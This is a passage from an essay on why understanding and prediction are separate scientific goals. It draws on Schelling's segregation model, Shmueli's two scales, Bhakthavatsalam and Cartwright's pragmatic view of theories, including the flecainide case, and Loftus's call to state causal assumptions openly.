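A sailor may want to know why the tide rises even if the tide table gives every time correctly. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) lists the intrinsic value of understanding among the goals that shape how people think about causes. A more accurate table wouldn't satisfy the sailor's curiosity, and doing better in a forecasting contest wouldn't show that the curiosity is mistaken. A broad predictive model would help only if someone could get an explanation out of it.

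Understanding doesn't always require accurate predictions. In *What's so special about empirical adequacy?*, Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright discuss a model by the economist Thomas Schelling, who put nickels and dimes on a checkerboard. He moved a coin only if at least two-thirds of its neighbours were of the other kind, yet the coins ended up in separate blocks. The model shows how neighbourhoods could become segregated even if everyone were willing to live in a fairly mixed one, though it makes no prediction about any real city.

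That is a possible explanation, but a city may have become segregated for other reasons, such as landlords refusing to rent to some families. To find out, someone has to work out what each explanation predicts and compare that with the evidence. So even people who value understanding for its own sake need predictions to check that they have understood.

### Theories as tools

Shmueli proposes treating explanatory power and predictive accuracy as two separate scales, so a model can do well on both, on one or on neither. Researchers can then say which matters more for their purpose and still report how the model does on the other.

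Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright go further and argue that a theory can be useful without getting most of its predictions right. It needs to be right only about the facts people rely on when they act. Some economic models, for example, assume that all consumers are identical, which implies that nobody ever trades. That is absurd as a description of a market, but such a model may still help economists study how total consumption rises and falls.

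Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright accept that a fact nobody needs today may turn out to be useful, but reply that looking for theories that are right about everything takes time and money. A harder problem is that people may not know which facts their actions rely on. Cardiologists were right that flecainide suppressed extra heartbeats, but it still killed patients through an effect the theory had left out. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright recommend building prototypes, keeping safety margins and checking repeatedly when lives are at stake. This is sound advice, but it means that people can't tell from the theory alone whether it is good enough for the job.

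In *Position: The Causal Revolution Needs Scientific Pragmatism*, Loftus (2024) also treats models as tools, and thinks that researchers hold causal models to too high a standard. A causal model needs more assumptions than a surface model, so reviewers have more to criticise. Loftus suspects that researchers therefore avoid stating causal assumptions and leave readers to draw the causal conclusions, but admits having no direct evidence about their motives. There is better evidence that papers imply causal claims without stating them. A review of 1,170 articles from leading health journals found that few stated an interest in estimating causal effects, but about 60% of the discussion sections recommended some action.

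Suppose a surface model predicts Y from X, and an experiment then changes X without affecting Y. The result refutes the claim that X causes Y, but not the surface model. Loftus favours causal models partly because experiments can refute them this way. Anyone who recommends changing X assumes that X affects Y, and other researchers can test that assumption more easily if their paper states it.
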